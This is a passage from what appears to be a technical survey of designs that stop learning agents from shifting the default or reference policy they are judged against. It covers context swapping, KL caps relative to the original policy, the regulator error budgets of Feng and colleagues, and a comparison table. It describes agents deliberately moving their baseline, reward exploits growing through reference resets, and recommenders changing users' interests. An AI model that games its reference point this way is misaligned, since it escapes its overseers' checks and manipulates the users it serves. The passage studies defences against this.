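An agent also has no reason to shift a default if the benefit will go to another agent. In context swapping, Krueger and colleagues train many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and rotate the learners among the copies at every step. If a fleet of robots changed households every period while each household kept its own default, a robot that spent a period at −4 would take the loss of 11, and the next robot to arrive would be free to go to 7. If the developer keeps the robots that score best, the robot that took the loss is less likely to be kept.

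The method did well in two small tests. When an outer loop copied the best learners, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without the loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared at every step, where up to 20 percent of actions were still cooperative. Q-learning, which had sometimes failed without swapping, never failed with it.

In the simulated news service, swapping had no clear effect on how far or how fast users changed when the outer loop was running. Without the loop, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think that swapping doesn't suit this setting, because the copies grow apart and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the test, users' interests changed less at first, while the learners were still inaccurate, and more once the learners became more accurate.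 Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner eventually returns to copies it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

The method also depends on the learners competing. If every robot runs the same policy and the developer trains that policy on the fleet's total reward, the policy benefits in the next period from a sacrifice in one household, whichever robot is there. The method doesn't suit agents that can't move, such as a personal assistant, which would be of little use to any of its users if it changed users every day.

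### Capping the total departure

A cap leaves every link in place and limits how far the loop can carry the agent. The designer keeps the first base policy, π₀, and requires every later policy to satisfy

KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) ≤ C,

however many times the reference has changed in between. The comparison has to be with π₀ itself, because a series of resets can hide most of the change.

In the earlier example of reference resets, a cap of 1 nat would have stopped the process between the second and third rounds, but by then the reward exploit could have grown from a probability of 0.1 percent to about 22 percent. A cap on the ratio of probabilities is stricter. If no action may become more than ten times as likely as it was under π₀, the exploit stays at or below 1 percent after any number of updates. The same cap also limits good behaviour that was initially rare. An answer with an original probability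 of one in a million could never exceed one in 100,000, however much people came to want it.

The nearest thing to a test of a cumulative cap is again the work on medical software by Feng and colleagues. One of their policies gives the regulator a budget for mistakes, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods to 0.2. Each test of an update uses part of the budget, and the regulator gets that part back once the test is more than 15 periods old. If the regulator never got it back, the budget would run down until hardly any update could pass, so a permanent cap eventually stops learning. The renewable budget permits slow drift, because about two bad approvals could get through in 150 periods.

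A second policy in the same study gives the regulator more budget whenever an update proves better than the best version so far. Both policies controlled bio-creep in the simulation where updates got steadily worse.

A designer also has to choose the size of the cap. Farquhar and colleagues object that KL divergence has no direct connection with how harmful an action is or how hard it is to supervise, and that the cap is difficult to set if nobody can tell when the agent is cheating. The cap also limits the agent's distance from an imitation of people, not from the people themselves, unless the base policy is something like the pessimistic imitator.

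### How the designs compare

| Design | Accidental drift | Deliberate shifting | Bias already in the default | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen default | Prevents it, but the default goes out of date | Prevents it | Keeps it | One set of demonstrations |
| Relearning from a separate group | Prevents it | Prevents it if the agent can't reach the group | Keeps it if the new demonstrators share it | A steady supply of demonstrations |
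| Testing against the original default too | Limits it | Gives the agent no new options, but allows lock-in | Keeps it, and may block a correction | Little, apart from disputes between the two defaults |
| Counterfactual learning | Prevents it if the agent's model is right | Prevents it | Keeps whatever the fixed policy would have taught | A lot of specification in advance |
| Myopic training or path-specific objectives | Doesn't prevent it | Removes the incentive in training, unless an outer loop restores it | Keeps it | Little, though path-specific objectives need a good simulation |
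| MONA | Doesn't prevent it | Removes the incentive, except to influence the approval | Keeps it, and may add the overseer's | Approval for every kind of step |
| Context swapping | Doesn't prevent it | Worked in two small tests but not in the recommender | Keeps it | Little, but many parallel environments |
| Cumulative cap | Limits it | Limits what the agent can gain | Keeps it, and resists large corrections | Little once someone has set the cap |

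None of these designs repairs errors that were in the data from the start. In the earlier example, a bias toward inaction moved the default from 2 to 0 and gave the agent more freedom. Freezing the default at 0 would make that extra freedom permanent.

Some of the designs also hinder later corrections. If the bias had produced an original default of 4 and the designer corrected it to 2, an agent that tests against both defaults still could not move from 4, because nothing is better than 4 under both models. A cumulative cap has a similar effect because it counts a correction the same as any other departure.

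New data can also repeat an old error. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that the original data for the pre-eclampsia score may already have been distorted. Some of the women may have taken aspirin because their doctors were worried about them, and so looked less at risk than they were. A holdout group wouldn't correct this, because doctors still treat its members as they ordinarily would.
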